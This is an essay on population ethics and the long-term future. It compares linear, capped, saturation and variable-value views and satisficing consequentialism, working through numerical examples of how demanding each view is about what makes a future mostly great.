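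Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories conflict with very plausible principles about when one prospect is better than another. Reckless theories also imply that any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite one. Ignoring very small probabilities isn't an easy solution either, because any outcome has a tiny probability if described in enough detail, so it is unclear which outcomes to ignore.

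Neither side has an answer without serious costs. The case for a cap is therefore that timidity may be easier to accept than recklessness.

### One formula, three caps

A cap can apply to different things, and whether a capped view is fussy depends largely on which. The same formula can illustrate three versions:

f(x) = x ÷ (1 + x)

Here x is an amount of value in units of common-sense utopia. One unit is worth 0.5, nine units are worth 0.9, and no amount is worth more than 1. The formula is only an illustration, chosen because it puts common-sense utopia halfway to the cap. These are the resulting scores:

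| Future | Cap on the whole universe, with 10²⁶ units elsewhere | Cap on humanity's difference, goods and bads separate | Cap on humanity's difference, goods minus bads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | About 10⁻²⁴ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wide utopia | About 0.01 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Flawed best future | About 1 | Just under 0.5 | About 1 |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |

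### A cap on the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it most natural to cap the value of the universe as a whole. Other civilisations then count towards the cap too. If they contribute K units and humanity adds x, humanity's contribution is:

f(K + x) − f(K) = x ÷ [(1 + K)(1 + K + x)]

Dividing this by the contribution of the best feasible future, which adds 10²⁴ units, gives the score:

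(x ÷ 10²⁴) × (1 + K + 10²⁴) ÷ (1 + K + x)

The first factor is the score on the linear view. If K is far above 10²⁴, the second factor is close to 1 for every future (at most about 1.01 when K is 10²⁶), so the cap makes almost no difference. The universe is already so close to the cap that humanity moves it along only a very short, almost straight stretch of the curve.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove similar results for other views on which the value of adding a life depends on who else exists. One is average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1. On this view, it is better to raise them all to 2 than to create any number of new people with a welfare of 1.5, since the new people can't bring the average above 1.5.

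Suppose the population also includes 10²⁰ animals with an average welfare of 0, whose lives neither option affects. The average is then close to 0 either way, and the better option is whichever adds more welfare in total. Creating the new people is therefore better if there are more than about seven billion of them.

In general, as this background population grows, average utilitarianism and variable-value views converge to a critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average welfare. Many egalitarian views converge to views that add up welfare but give extra weight to the worse off.

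Tarsney and Thomas work out what this means for extinction. They suppose that 10¹⁷ future people would have twice the welfare of the ten billion alive now, and that the chance of a catastrophe that prevents their existence is 50%. By their figures, reducing that chance by one in a billion is worth the following share of the present generation's welfare:

| View | Background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
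|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | None | 2 billionths |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 4 millionths |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Critical-level view | Any | 2% |

The larger backgrounds are realistic. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Weighting them by lifespan and number of brain cells reduces the figure to about 10¹³, while counting all vertebrates from the past 500 million years equally raises it to 5 × 10²⁰. Other civilisations could add far more, because the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part humanity could ever reach.

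None of their theorems covers a cap on total value, so the claim that such a cap is almost linear depends on the calculation with K, which has two weaknesses.

The first is that nobody knows K. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the universe very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations if it is as large as leading theories suggest. Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of such civilisations "entirely speculative". Suppose there is a 99% chance that K is 10²⁶ and a 1% chance that it is 0. If K is 10²⁶, either future adds too little value to affect the averages. On average, a guaranteed common-sense utopia adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the value of the universe, and the best feasible future adds 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Common-sense utopia therefore scores 0.5, just as it would if humanity were certainly alone.

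The same result would hold with a one-in-a-trillion chance of an empty universe, because humanity can make a noticeable difference to the total only in that case. But the universe would have to be very nearly empty, since common-sense utopia would score a third if K were 1 and a twelfth if K were 10. So a cap on the value of the whole universe leads to fussiness only if humanity is extremely unlikely to be practically alone.

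The shape of the curve matters as well. Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on the fact that a smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. But what counts as short depends on how quickly the curve bends, and humanity's share of the total value says nothing about that. Suppose value is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which also has a cap of 1. Humanity's contribution is then:

e⁻ᴷ × (1 − e⁻ˣ)

The factor e⁻ᴷ is the same for every future, so it doesn't affect the scores. Common-sense utopia scores about 0.63 however many civilisations exist elsewhere. On this version, value elsewhere makes everything humanity does matter less, but it doesn't make the view any fussier.

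### Counting goods and bads separately

Someone who thinks that distant aliens should have no effect on how good humanity's future is can cap the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill then distinguish two ways of dealing with bads. One is to apply the cap to goods and bads separately:

V = f(goods) − f(bads)

The flawed best future has 10²⁴ units of goods, which are worth almost 1, and one unit of bads, which subtracts 0.5. It scores just under 0.5, so it is not even a mostly-great future.

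Moorhouse and MacAskill use a similar example, in which a civilisation has settled 10²² stars and one part in 10²² of what it produces is bad. The same share of the world's wealth today would be less than a ten-millionth of a dollar. This tiny share of bads is enough to halve the score, because the bads start from zero, where the curve is steepest, and one star's worth takes them halfway to their own limit. The goods are already near the cap, so more of them would add almost nothing. The effect of the bads therefore depends on their absolute amount, however small a share of the future they are.

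When goods are near the cap, a tenth of a unit of bads leaves a score of 0.91, one unit leaves 0.5 and ten units leave 0.09. Many people also think the worst futures are much worse than the best ones are good. If bads could subtract up to 10 instead of 1, about a twentieth of a unit would be enough to stop a future from being mostly great.

Separate counting has the stranger implication that adding societies that would each be good by themselves can make the future worse. Suppose a society produces one unit of goods and a hundredth of a unit of bads around each star. The future's score is 0.49 with one star and reaches its maximum of 0.82 with ten. Every star after the tenth lowers the score, which falls back to 0.49 with a hundred stars and to about 10⁻²⁰ with 10²² stars.

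The limit on bads is also hard to defend. Suppose a world contains a million units of bads and no goods. Its value is then within a millionth of the lowest possible, so no amount of extra suffering can subtract more than a millionth. Adding a thousandth of a unit of goods would raise the value by almost a thousandth. Adding that small amount of happiness together with any amount of suffering would therefore be an improvement, a conclusion Moorhouse and MacAskill call "totally wrong". Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such limits, because each additional year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad than the one before.

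Without a limit on bads, the formula becomes f(goods) − bads. One unit of bads then cancels everything good about the best feasible future. Views of this kind are even fussier about bads, though Moorhouse and MacAskill consider them perhaps the least implausible capped views.

### Counting goods minus bads

The other way is to subtract the bads from the goods first and then apply the cap:

V = f(goods − bads)

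A negative balance is as bad as an equally large positive balance is good. The flawed best future has a balance of 10²⁴ − 1 units, so it scores about 1, and it would still do so if the bads were half as large as the goods. Common-sense utopia scores 0.5 and wide utopia about 1, so a wide range of futures counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is probably easygoing.

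They object that a tiny shift in the balance of goods and bads can greatly change the value of a huge future. A universe with 10²² units of goods and 10²² units of bads scores 0, the same as extinction. Nine more units of goods would raise its score to 0.9, making it a near-best future, and nine more units of bads would lower its score to −0.9. A change of less than one part in 10²¹ can therefore turn a near-worst future into a near-best one.

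A defender can reply that this follows from a premise many people accept. If goods cancel out bads, the balanced universe is no better or worse than an empty one, and adding nine utopias to it should do as much good as adding them to the empty one. Anyone who finds the result absurd may in fact doubt that happiness in one galaxy can make up for torture in another. This doubt also applies to the linear view, which adds up goods and subtracts bads in the same way.

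Counting goods and bads separately errs in the opposite direction. A universe with 10²⁴ units of goods and 10²² units of bads has a hundred times as much good as bad, yet its score is only about 10⁻²² because the values of both are close to their limits.

If a future's value has no lower limit, or a very low one, counting goods minus bads can also favour extinction, for the reasons given in the previous section.

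### Stochastic dominance

Both ways of capping humanity's difference conflict with a widely accepted principle about risk. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every level of goodness, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it gives a higher chance. The principle is that a prospect is better than any prospect it dominates, which seems obvious.

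To see how a capped view violates this, suppose a coin has already settled how much value exists in the rest of the universe, but nobody knows how it landed. Heads means there is none, and tails means there are 3 units. Humanity can choose between two plans, neither of which produces any bads:

| Plan | Heads: 0 units elsewhere | Tails: 3 units elsewhere | Average capped difference |
|---|---|---|---|
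| Steady | Adds 3, for a total of 3 | Adds 3, for a total of 6 | 0.75 |
| Uneven | Adds 7, for a total of 7 | Adds 1, for a total of 4 | 0.69 |

The steady plan gives the universe an equal chance of 3 or 6 units, while the uneven plan gives it an equal chance of 4 or 7, so the uneven plan dominates. But the steady plan ranks higher on a view that caps the value of the difference humanity makes, because f(3) is 0.75, while the average of f(7) and f(1) is 0.69. Capping the value of the whole universe would avoid this mistake, since value would then depend only on the totals.

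*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) discusses the same problem in charitable giving. Many donors who want to do the most good prefer a safe way of helping to a risky one with a higher expected value. The paper argues that this caution makes sense only if the donors are averse to risk in the difference they make themselves, which is not the same as wanting the world to be better. It concludes that such preferences cannot come from pure benevolence, but doesn't claim that they are always wrong.

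They also show that people with these preferences can collectively defeat their own aims. For example, suppose a thousand civilisations can each either add 3 units for certain or toss their own coin to add 7 or 1. If each caps the value it places on the difference it makes, they all choose the safe option and produce 3,000 units together. If they had all tossed their coins, they would have been virtually certain to produce more than 3,600.

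*Better difference-making views*, a post about such preferences, suggests a repair that ignores which outcomes happen together and instead compares each option's outcomes sorted from worst to best. In the coin example, the sorted totals are 0 and 3 for extinction, 3 and 6 for the steady plan, and 4 and 7 for the uneven plan. Compared with extinction, the steady plan adds 3 in each position and the uneven plan adds 4, so the view now prefers the uneven plan.

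However, the repair may make the view fussy again. Suppose the amount of value elsewhere is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10³⁰ units. A gamble with probability p of the best feasible future then raises almost every position in the sorted list by p × 10²⁴ units, while a guaranteed common-sense utopia raises every position by one unit. The gamble is therefore better whenever p is more than about 10⁻²⁴, as the linear view also implies.

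Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, makes a related argument without a cap. He shows that if people are uncertain enough, for other reasons, about how much value their options have, stochastic dominance alone can support most of the plausible recommendations of expected value. He finds maximising expected value less plausible when the risks are extreme and very improbable, and argues that stochastic dominance avoids most of its pitfalls. People can therefore respect dominance without accepting every long shot. In the sorted version, too, a guaranteed common-sense utopia would beat the 0.001% gamble if the universe were more likely than not to be empty.

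### Are most plausible views fussy?

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy. They think linear views and most capped views are fussy, and that the exception, a low cap on the difference humanity makes, applied to goods minus bads, is narrow and implausible. For several reasons, their survey of views may not support so strong a conclusion.

Both ways of capping humanity's difference violate stochastic dominance, so it can't be the reason to prefer separate counting. Only the easygoing version faces the objection that tiny shifts in the balance matter too much. That objection has to be weighed against separate counting's implication that ten good societies are better than a hundred.

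Separate counting may not always be fussy either. If bads are 1% of goods, any civilisation that settles between 2 and about 95 stars has a mostly-great future. The view is fussy if people are very likely to spread much further or to produce a larger share of bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example assumes that people have settled every reachable star. If civilisation had a substantial chance of staying small and mostly good, mostly-great futures would not be rare.

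The height of the cap also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that a higher cap would allow for more bads, but reply that it would make the view closer to linear and so fussy for the usual reasons. An intermediate cap can partly avoid both problems. For example, if value is x ÷ (10²¹ + x), with goods and bads counted separately, a wide utopia with bads at 1% of goods scores about 0.82. On this view, a future can score well despite both imperfect use of the stars and a moderate amount of suffering.

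The other reply is more convincing. With such a high cap, common-sense utopia scores only about 10⁻²¹, so the 0.001% gamble beats it again and the view loses the main reason for having a cap.

A logarithmic value function has no cap but grows more and more slowly, so it keeps some of that reason. If the value of humanity's goods is ln(1 + x), common-sense utopia scores about 0.013, which is low but more than a thousand times the minimum score of the 0.001% gamble. Wide utopia scores 0.92. If we subtract ln(1 + bads) for bads, the flawed best future scores 0.99, and a wide utopia remains mostly great until bads reach about one part in 10¹².

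Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views like this because they share most of the problems of capped views and are still fanatical in principle. They also consider these views fussier than capped ones. They are right about common-sense utopia, but a logarithmic view is far more forgiving of a single star's worth of bads than a view with a low cap that counts goods and bads separately.

These examples don't show that easygoing views are likely to be right. Easygoing views all put a particular number on how quickly value levels off, and it is hard to see what would justify one number over another. Several also cap or compress the difference humanity makes, so they can rank one prospect above another that is better by every measure of total goodness. But fussy views require accepting the 0.001% gamble, or regarding one bad star among 10²² as a loss of half of all value. Anyone who finds these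 conclusions harder to accept than a violation of stochastic dominance can reasonably prefer an easygoing view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument is therefore strongest as a conditional. If value adds up without limit, or if the universe is certainly full of other civilisations and the cap has a suitable shape, a great future must put nearly all reachable resources to nearly their best use. If goods and bads have separate low limits, a great future must be either small or almost free of bads. How many views are fussy depends on facts about aliens, expansion and suffering as well as on the formulas. It also depends on adding all goods into one total before applying any limit, which a view that limits the value of similar lives does not do.

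## Value that stops growing when lives are alike

The caps in the previous section limit the total value from all kinds of goods. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that came out of joint work with Tarsney, MacAskill instead proposes limiting how much each kind of life can contribute. On this view, welfare is what makes a future good, but a happy life adds less and less once a great many similar lives exist.

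MacAskill wants to avoid the conclusion that the best future is a universe full of copies. He compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but almost all prominent theories of population ethics imply the opposite.

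The argument that Homogeneity is better than Variety relies on two principles. Pareto holds that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Anonymity holds that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Suppose everyone in Variety rises to the level of its best-off person. By Pareto, this is an improvement. The improved world has the same number of people at each level of welfare as Homogeneity, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. MacAskill keeps both principles only for comparisons in which the kinds of life stay the same.

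### A map of possible lives

MacAskill pictures every possible kind of life or experience as a point on a map, with similar kinds close together. An experience's place depends on qualities such as mood, complexity and subject, but not on how much welfare it contains. A world's value depends on how brightly its inhabitants light up the map.

Each happy life adds intensity to its own point and to points nearby. The total intensity at a point s is:

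I(s) = Σ uᵢ × σ(tᵢ, s)

Here uᵢ is the welfare of life i and tᵢ is its place on the map. The weight σ is 1 at that place and falls to 0 at a certain distance, which may be greater for better lives. A function φ then turns intensity into brightness, which rises more and more slowly towards a maximum of 1. The value of the world is:

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds

I⁺ is the intensity from happy lives, and I⁻ is the intensity from unhappy ones. C(s) sets how much value each point can contribute, and its total over the map is finite.

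The Forethought draft illustrates this with a map of nine cells, each worth at most 1. Copies of a single life can add value to at most six cells, so their total value stays below 6, while a varied population can approach 9. Copies could still achieve about two thirds of the possible value on this small map, but MacAskill thinks a realistic map would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, and copies of one life would add value to only a tiny fraction of them.

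The formula needs a distance between any two kinds of life, but the draft gives no way to measure it. MacAskill leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could supply the distances. For now, he treats the map as a mathematical structure, chosen because it gives plausible rankings.

### A million copies or a thousand different lives

Suppose an excellent life has a welfare of 10 and a good life has a welfare of 8. If we simply add up welfare, a million copies of one excellent life are worth 10 million and a thousand different good lives are worth 8,000, so the copies are 1,250 times as good.

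Now suppose no single kind of life can contribute more value than K. If lives of one kind have a total welfare of x, let their value be Kx ÷ (K + x), and assume the thousand good lives are too different to affect one another's value.

| Most that one kind of life can add (K) | A million copies | A thousand different lives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 100 | About 7,400 |
| 8,000 | About 8,000 | About 8,000 |
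| 1 billion | About 9.9 million | About 8,000 |
| No limit | 10 million | 8,000 |

The thousand different lives are worth more than the million copies only if K is below about 8,000, the value of 800 excellent lives counted in full. MacAskill prefers a far higher limit. In one of his illustrations, reaching half the limit takes trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas. With a limit that high, a million copies would lose almost no value to saturation and would be worth far more than the thousand different lives.

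The saturation view does not treat copies as worthless. In a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill contrasts it with the idea, which Bostrom explored and argued against in 2006, that two identical experiences are a single experience. If that were right, a second identical experience would add nothing, but changing the shade of one background object would make it count in full. On the saturation view, the second experience adds almost as much as the first, whether or not the shade is changed.

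### Wide utopia on the map

MacAskill thinks that if the saturation view is right, the best kind of future is "a very narrow target". A future full of joyful and very diverse lives, all human or inspired by humans, could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value because it had no alien-like or artificial forms of life.

How well wide utopia does depends on how much of the map its kinds of life cover and on how much it takes to light the map up. Suppose M units of value, spread evenly, would bring the whole map to half its maximum brightness. If a future spreads x units over a share a of the map, its value as a fraction of the maximum is:

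a × x ÷ (aM + x)

The best feasible future spreads its 10²⁴ units over the whole map, while wide utopia spreads 10²² units over only part of it. These are wide utopia's scores:

| Units needed for half brightness (M) | Its lives cover 60% of the map | Its lives cover 5% of the map |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 10²² | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the top row, resources are so plentiful that using them inefficiently hardly matters, and the score depends on coverage. Here saturation does replace one narrow target with another, unless the kinds of life that people would choose anyway happen to cover most of the map. In the bottom row, resources are too scarce for anyone to make much of the map bright, so the view is practically linear and wide utopia scores 0.01 again. Common-sense utopia scores 10⁻¹⁸ or less in every case.

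MacAskill's illustrative figures point to the bottom row. If there are 10²⁴ kinds of life and each needs 10³⁶ replicas to get halfway to its limit, half brightness takes 10⁶⁰ lives. Wide utopia has 10³³ people at a time, so if each lives for a century, it would have about 10⁴¹ lives in ten billion years. Even the best feasible future, with a hundred times as much value, could be spread over a billion kinds of life and lose only about 1% to saturation. On these figures, a great future would need some variety among the best lives, but far less than the greatest possible variety.

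The saturation view has another problem when resources are plentiful. Because it limits goods and bads separately, a small proportion of suffering can cancel almost all the value of the goods, as it can on capped views with separate limits. Suppose the wide utopia in the top left cell of the table also contained suffering equal to 1% of its goods and spread over just as much of the map. The suffering would be nearly saturated too, so the score would fall from 0.60 to less than 0.004. In the row below, the same proportion of suffering would lower the score only from 0.38 to 0.37.

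A future's score also depends on what it is compared with. If even the best feasible future is unlikely to light up more than a tenth of the map, a wide utopia that fully lights up a twentieth scores 0.5. People might also make the future more or less varied without aiming at the best outcome. MacAskill worries that if everyone tries to make their own life as good as possible, they may all end up with the same few ways of living.

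### Variable-value views

Thomas Hurka (1983) and Yew-Kwang Ng (1989) had already proposed that extra people add less value as a population grows. These variable-value views, according to the online survey *Population Ethics*, resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. A simple formula of this kind is:

V = average welfare × N ÷ (1 + N ÷ 10¹⁰)

N is the number of people. The second factor can't exceed 10¹⁰, so once a population is far larger than that, only its average welfare matters.

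Suppose, as in the discussion of critical levels, that people have a welfare of 10 in both utopias and 1,000 in the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia then scores 0.009 and wide utopia 0.01. Scale hardly matters on this view, but a future still needs the best lives to score well. If the best feasible future instead had a hundred times as many people as wide utopia, all with a welfare of 10, common-sense utopia would score 0.91 and wide utopia almost exactly 1. So this kind of view is easygoing if the best future is better only because it is bigger.

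Variable-value views ignore what the extra people are like, so a billion copies of one person are worth exactly as much as a billion different people with the same welfare. These views also make the value of one group depend on almost every other group, however different. On the saturation view, by contrast, the combined value of two populations that cover separate parts of the map is the sum of their individual values, according to the Forethought draft.

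Saturation has an advantage over the caps in the previous section. Caps on the difference humanity makes violate stochastic dominance, but saturation doesn't, because it applies to everyone in the universe. Even so, distant aliens reduce the value of human lives only if their lives are similar to ours.

### Do people value numbers in proportion?

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. In one, 789 Americans chose which of two civilisations should come into existence, one ten times the size of the other. The researchers told them that both would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), where 4 meant no preference. These are the average answers:

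| Sizes compared | Everyone happy | Everyone unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

On a linear view, the larger happy civilisation is ten times as good in every row. Participants favoured it less as the numbers grew, and slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Their median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. For unhappy civilisations, they preferred fewer people more strongly as the numbers grew, so their answers don't support limiting how much bads count in the same way as goods.

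In another experiment, 369 participants rated how adding one very happy person would change the value of a world, with 4 meaning no change. The average rating was 5.64 for an empty world and 4.74 for a world of ten billion people with neutral lives. This fits a variable-value view, but Caviola and colleagues point out that people may care about average happiness, which one person changes far more in an empty world.

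In a third experiment, 213 participants judged whether a thousand people at the maximum happiness of 100 would be better than a billion people at 50. On average they leaned towards the thousand. Those asked to think carefully leaned that way less strongly (an average of 3.55) than those who followed their first reaction (2.91).

These results are evidence that most people don't intuitively value happy populations in proportion to their size, but weaker evidence about what is actually valuable. Several participants still worried about overcrowding, and their enthusiasm for larger populations also fell when everyone's life was neutral. The experiments also didn't vary how similar people's lives were, so they don't test whether copies add less value.

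### Is variety good in itself?

Some readers don't share the intuition that Variety is better than Homogeneity. One commenter on *The Saturation View* called this intuition a psychological illusion, arguing that people find monotony unpleasant and can't really imagine a repeated life that never becomes boring. If the example already fixes everyone's welfare, counting the lack of variety as a further loss would count it twice.

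MacAskill replies that many people would choose a long life of different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of their best moment, even if they would never get bored. If variety matters within a life, it may matter between lives too. The analogy is also part of his answer to Elliott Thornley, who objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. The same objection could be made to a varied life, since some of its moments are not the best possible, though the life as a whole is richer. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because nobody experiences the whole of a varied universe the way a person experiences the whole of a varied life. MacAskill answers that the boundaries between people may not matter morally, but those who reject that claim have little reason to accept the analogy.

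Another reader argues that the problem with copies is a lack of welfare. If good relationships require people to differ, a world of clones would contain less welfare, and a theory could still simply add welfare up. The best future might then repeat whole communities, which the reader finds much less objectionable than a world of clones. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that variety matters as a by-product of free people discovering what is worth doing. It also objects that a theorist who shapes a theory to fit his own intuitions will get the results he wants.

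The criticism of the map is most serious for the repugnant conclusion. MacAskill avoids that conclusion by assuming that barely good lives can light up only a limited part of the map. In the nine-cell example they have a single cell, so no number of them can be worth more than 1. A commenter on *The Saturation View* called this assumption ad hoc, since barely good lives might be just as varied as excellent ones. The Forethought draft replies that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely good form. This is plausible for single experiences but not for whole lives, which can combine great joy with great misery and be barely worth living overall. MacAskill prefers to apply the view to experiences and accept that enough of these "rollercoaster" lives could be better than any utopia.

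He has another reason for that choice. If whole lives were the basic unit, it could be better to help someone with an unusual life than someone worse off whose life resembled many others, even if the second person would gain more.

### When the map is already full

If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every kind of life may already contribute as much value as it can, and then nothing people do could improve the world. MacAskill accepts that this may well be our situation. His preferred solution uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that one more happy life always adds at least an infinitely small amount of value. This keeps the ranking of actions but makes all the differences between them tiny. A finite common-sense utopia and a finite wide utopia would still both add almost no value.

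However, a hard limit, like other caps, lets people who hold this view turn down long shots. The view also gives a reason for value to stop growing at some point, because any further gain would have to come from more lives like those that already exist in abundance. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why value should have a ceiling at all, since a logarithm also rises more and more slowly. But the same reader noted that without a ceiling, the repugnant conclusion returns with far larger numbers.

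Suffering is the hardest case for this view, as it is for other views that limit how bad the world can be. On this view, one more victim of a common torture makes the world almost no worse, even though the torture is just as bad for that victim. Suppose someone thinks the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering, and they can either act or do nothing. Acting would add one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it is full. If the existing suffering is great enough, the view implies that they should act.

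MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. Letting suffering add up without limit would avoid the problem, but it could then justify accepting an enormous amount of suffering for certain to prevent a tiny chance of an even larger amount. He would rather make the limit on bads astronomically high, so that cheap suffering arises only among astronomical numbers of near-copies. This would also make small amounts of suffering less likely to spoil a good future, since they would no longer come close to the limit.

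## Accepting what is good enough

Satisficing requires people to choose a future that is good enough, not the best one possible. It doesn't limit how valuable a future can be. If common-sense utopia is good enough, nobody has to risk it for the greater value that settling space could bring.

### From selling a house to sheltering a family

The idea comes from economics, where the standard theory assumed that people compare all their options and choose the best. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people can do this when a choice is at all complex. He suggested that they instead divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then look for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

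Someone selling a house might accept any offer above $15,000, treating $16,000 and $25,000 alike. Simon pointed out that this can be rational, because offers may arrive one at a time and the seller may have to answer each before she sees the next. To calculate the best price to hold out for, she would need to know how likely every future offer is. In practice she starts with a high minimum, sees what people offer and adjusts it.

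This method can save an enormous amount of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he cut the number he had to examine in two positions to fewer than 100.

Simon called the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory options the aspiration level, and he expected it to rise when people find satisfactory options easily and fall when they don't. If a civilisation behaved this way and reached common-sense utopia without much trouble, it would soon stop thinking of one solar system as enough.

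In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote turned satisficing into a moral theory. In one of his examples, a hotel manager finds a poor family whose car has broken down outside. She offers them a free cabin, choosing the first suitable one on her list without checking whether another is nicer. Slote thought she did nothing wrong, because an act can be right without having the best consequences available.

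Slote also thought people may turn down a better option they know about and could easily take. Simon's reasons don't support this. A seller who has offers of $16,000 and $25,000 saves no effort by accepting the lower one. If someone could choose between a common-sense utopia and a wide utopia by pressing one of two buttons, the case for letting them choose the smaller one would have to rest on moral grounds.

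### Where to put the threshold

When people don't know what their choices will lead to, "good enough" can apply to the outcomes themselves, to expected value, or to the probability of reaching a certain outcome. The difference is very large for gambles on the far future. Suppose value is linear and 1 unit, the value of a common-sense utopia, is good enough:

| Option | Worst outcome | Expected value | Chance of at least 1 unit |
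|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed common-sense utopia | 1 unit | 1 unit | 100% |
| 99% chance of wide utopia, otherwise extinction | 0 | 9.9 × 10²¹ units | 99% |
| 60% chance of the best feasible future, otherwise extinction | 0 | 6 × 10²³ units | 60% |
| One in 10²⁴ chance of the best feasible future, otherwise extinction | 0 | 1 unit | 1 in 10²⁴ |

If every possible outcome must be good enough, as in Simon's rule, only the guarantee passes. If only the expected value must be good enough, all four options pass, including the last, which is almost certain to end in extinction. If the aim is to maximise the probability of at least 1 unit, the guarantee is the best option.

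Simon's rule is too strict for choices about the future of humanity, because every realistic option has some chance of ending in extinction. He acknowledged that his rule might leave people with no acceptable option, and expected them to lower their aspirations or look for new options. He had seen people look for new options when he gave students and friends a business problem. One of the options could bring a very large profit or ruin, with a probability they couldn't calculate. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the given options, and tried to invent safer ones.

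A threshold on expected value has the opposite fault, because it treats long shots the same way the linear view does. Someone who turned to satisficing because the one in 10²⁴ gamble seemed absurd would still have to accept that the gamble is permissible.

Maximising the probability of at least one unit avoids this, but it amounts to a very abrupt cap on value: it is equivalent to assigning 1 to every future with at least one unit and 0 to all others, then maximising expected value. So it ranks a 90.0001% chance of common-sense utopia above a 90% chance of the best feasible future. It also treats all failures alike. It would favour a plan that slightly raised the chance of a common-sense utopia, even if failure would then lead to a galaxy of torment instead of extinction.

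A milder rule accepts any option with, say, at least a 95% chance of 1 unit. The first two options in the table then pass, and someone who cares about scale can choose the second. This rule still ignores how bad a failure would be, and there is no obvious reason to set the threshold at 95% rather than 90% or 99%. If humanity's chance of survival is only 80% whatever people do, no option passes.

The threshold could also depend on what is available. Thomas Hurka, who proposed one of the variable-value views, distinguished absolute satisficing, which sets a fixed level, from comparative satisficing, which requires an option close enough to the best one. Comparative satisficing is little help to someone with a fussy value system. If "close enough" means half as good and the best feasible future is available, wide utopia isn't good enough on the linear view, because it scores 0.01.

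### The waste is still a loss

According to Portmore's *Consequentialism*, the defining feature of consequentialism is that it ranks outcomes and then judges acts by some increasing function of that ranking. Satisficers change only the function, so a satisficer with linear values still thinks that a common-sense utopia wastes nearly all the possible value, even if the people who settled for it did nothing wrong.

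A satisficer can't object to the 60–40 gamble either, at least if her threshold is on expected value. Satisficing removes the duty to gamble with everyone's lives, but it doesn't forbid it. People who think the gamble would be wrong need a separate principle against it.

### Preventing something better for no reason

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulates several versions of the theory and objects that they all let people bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one.

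Suppose wide utopia will come about unless someone presses a button that confines humanity to one star, where people will live in a common-sense utopia. Pressing it doesn't benefit her. If 1 unit of value is good enough, she is allowed to press it on a whim and destroy almost 10²² units. Her choice is much harder to excuse than that of Slote's hotel manager, because she goes out of her way to make things worse, while the manager merely stops looking for a better cabin.

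Satisficing consequentialism is unpopular because it permits gratuitously poor choices. Slater says in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that many find the theory "wildly implausible" and that philosophers have widely rejected it for more than twenty years.

One reply is that an outcome is good enough only if a better one would require an appreciable personal sacrifice. John Turri defends a condition like this in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, a response to the philosopher Tim Mulgan. Under this condition, pressing the button is wrong because leaving it alone requires no sacrifice.

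Turri also considers a case in which Mary can throw a heavier bag or a lighter one, and throwing the heavier one would do more good but require an appreciable sacrifice from her. The case is meant to show that the theory wrongly permits her to throw the lighter bag. Turri answers that sacrifice is only a necessary condition for permissibly doing less good, so the theory doesn't imply that Mary may throw the lighter bag. He also finds it unclear whether she must throw the heavier one, because intuitions about what morality requires become less clear when doing better involves real sacrifice.

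This answer protects the theory by leaving it incomplete. A necessary condition can rule out pressing the button, but it can't show that settling for common-sense utopia is ever permissible.

Bradley argues that adding personal sacrifice doesn't solve the problem. One difficulty is that a better outcome can require a sacrifice from someone merely because she would lose something by it. A ruler whose power depends on keeping everyone in one solar system would make an appreciable sacrifice by not pressing the button. If that excused her, she would be permitted to press it, and the future would lose almost 10²² units.

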